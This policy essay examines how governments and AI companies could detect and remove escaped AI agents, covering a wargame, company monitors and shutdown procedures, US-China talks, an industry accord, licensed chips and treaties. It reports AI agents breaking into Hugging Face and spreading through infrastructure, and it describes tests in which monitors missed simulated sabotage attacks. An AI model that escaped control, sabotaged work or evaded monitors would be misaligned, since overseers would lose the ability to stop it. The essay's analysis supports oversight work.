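Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and protecting military communications. In all four runs, participants also wanted a back channel to China set up before the crisis, and a way to shut down particular systems instead of all of them. They noted that the US government was poorly equipped to do this.

Many participants doubted that any response to the rogue AI could work. This is weak evidence about real removal, because in the scenario the agents had already spread through the world's infrastructure. All the participants played American officials, so nobody had to decide whether China would believe an American claim that no government was behind the attack. The finding about blame is more useful, since it does not depend on how capable the AI is.

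### What exists in December 2026

OpenAI changed its shutdown procedure after the Hugging Face incident. An AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff if an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. OpenAI wants shutdown to become fully automatic in severe cases. It says its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but OpenAI designed the system after that incident, so this is limited evidence that it would catch a different one.

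Anthropic has focused on testing whether its monitors notice sabotage. Axios reports that across ten trials of 40 simulated attacks, the monitors missed half of the attacks in every trial and caught only eight in every trial. METR spent three weeks attacking the system and found more weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. These companies wrote their own procedures and can change them. The procedures also apply only to agents that the company is running, so they don't help with a copy on someone else's server.

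The United States and China held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in 2023. At follow-up talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That November, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest revived in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals.

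In September 2026 the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical statements. They commit the governments to exchanging views and setting up the channel, but not to reporting any particular incident or removing anything. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

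Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country might be enough to trigger a warning. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

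The next exchange was due in November. Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should be involved in any major military decision. Press accounts of the summit do not make clear whether the planned exchange took place.

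Three days before the summit, the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that China objected, so the dispute that derailed the 2024 talks continues. A working channel would still be valuable, because the exercise suggests that an early message saying "this was not us" could prevent a disastrous mistake, although the other side would need some reason to believe it.

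The third arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the one-page accord covers internal controls on models, a team to run them, an outside auditor and a board committee to supervise both. Signing was voluntary, and the accord seems to have no legal force. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that the government had not given its new AI task force a stated role in enforcing it.

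On 3 December, the companies agreed with officials to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

If the companies keep to these dates, escapes may become less likely. But the commitments cover only each company's own models and don't require it to search for anyone else's. Amazon and Microsoft, which run two of the largest cloud businesses, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese company. A joint search could also create antitrust problems. Crowell & Moring warns that the signatories' plan to meet and set standards may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.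 A law that explicitly allowed companies to work together against escaped AI would stop them from using legal risk as an excuse for delay.

### Licensed chips

In 2024 the Center for New American Security, a Washington research organisation, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid licence. Owners would have to renew the licence regularly, and an authority could refuse renewal if it suspected a data centre of hosting escaped AI. The chips would then stop working without anyone entering the building, which could make a large difference in a barred territory or a country with an unwilling government. According to Axios, the organisation thinks existing versions of the technology need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to get round them.

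The main objection is that licensing works only if every country with advanced chips adopts it. China would probably see a licence as a weapon if Washington could cancel it, and would then have another reason to make its own chips. Advocates could reply that each government might license the chips its own companies make, under a shared standard that the others can check. This would still need China's consent, but Washington and Beijing could negotiate it before a crisis, while neither has a copy of an escaped AI to hide.

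Chips without the mechanism are a smaller problem because they gradually go out of use. If a fifth of those remaining were retired each year, 33% would be left after five years and 11% after ten. Because this turnover takes years, licensing would help little with an escape in 2027. It would also never cover ordinary computers, so it is useful only as long as copies still need specialised hardware.

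### Treaties with terms for outsiders

A treaty normally binds only the states that join it, but one on escaped AI could also set terms for dealing with states that stay out. Members might sell advanced chips only to states that admit inspectors, or cut network links to a state that refused a search. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, similarly restricted trade with countries outside the treaty in the chemicals it controls.

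The strongest objection is that such terms put the least pressure on the states that matter most. A small country that imports all its chips would give in, but one that makes its own could refuse. Other countries can collect the global minimum tax when a haven does not, but if a country refused these terms, the copies of the AI there would remain.

Supporters can reply that punishment need not be the main incentive. An escaped AI threatens its host too, so many governments would want help finding copies, and a treaty could offer inspectors, equipment and protection for military secrets found during a search. The treaty could also take effect only once both the United States and China had joined, so that neither would have to open its data centres while the other's stayed closed. These terms would most help hosts that couldn't remove copies on their own and governments that need assurance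 about their rivals, but a government that valued its copies more than anything the members could offer would still refuse.

Treaties can also be slow to take effect. The UN Cybercrime Convention is still far from taking effect more than a year after it opened for signature. A treaty on escaped AI would have to be in force before the escape, so governments would have to adopt it while they still disagree about whether the danger is real.
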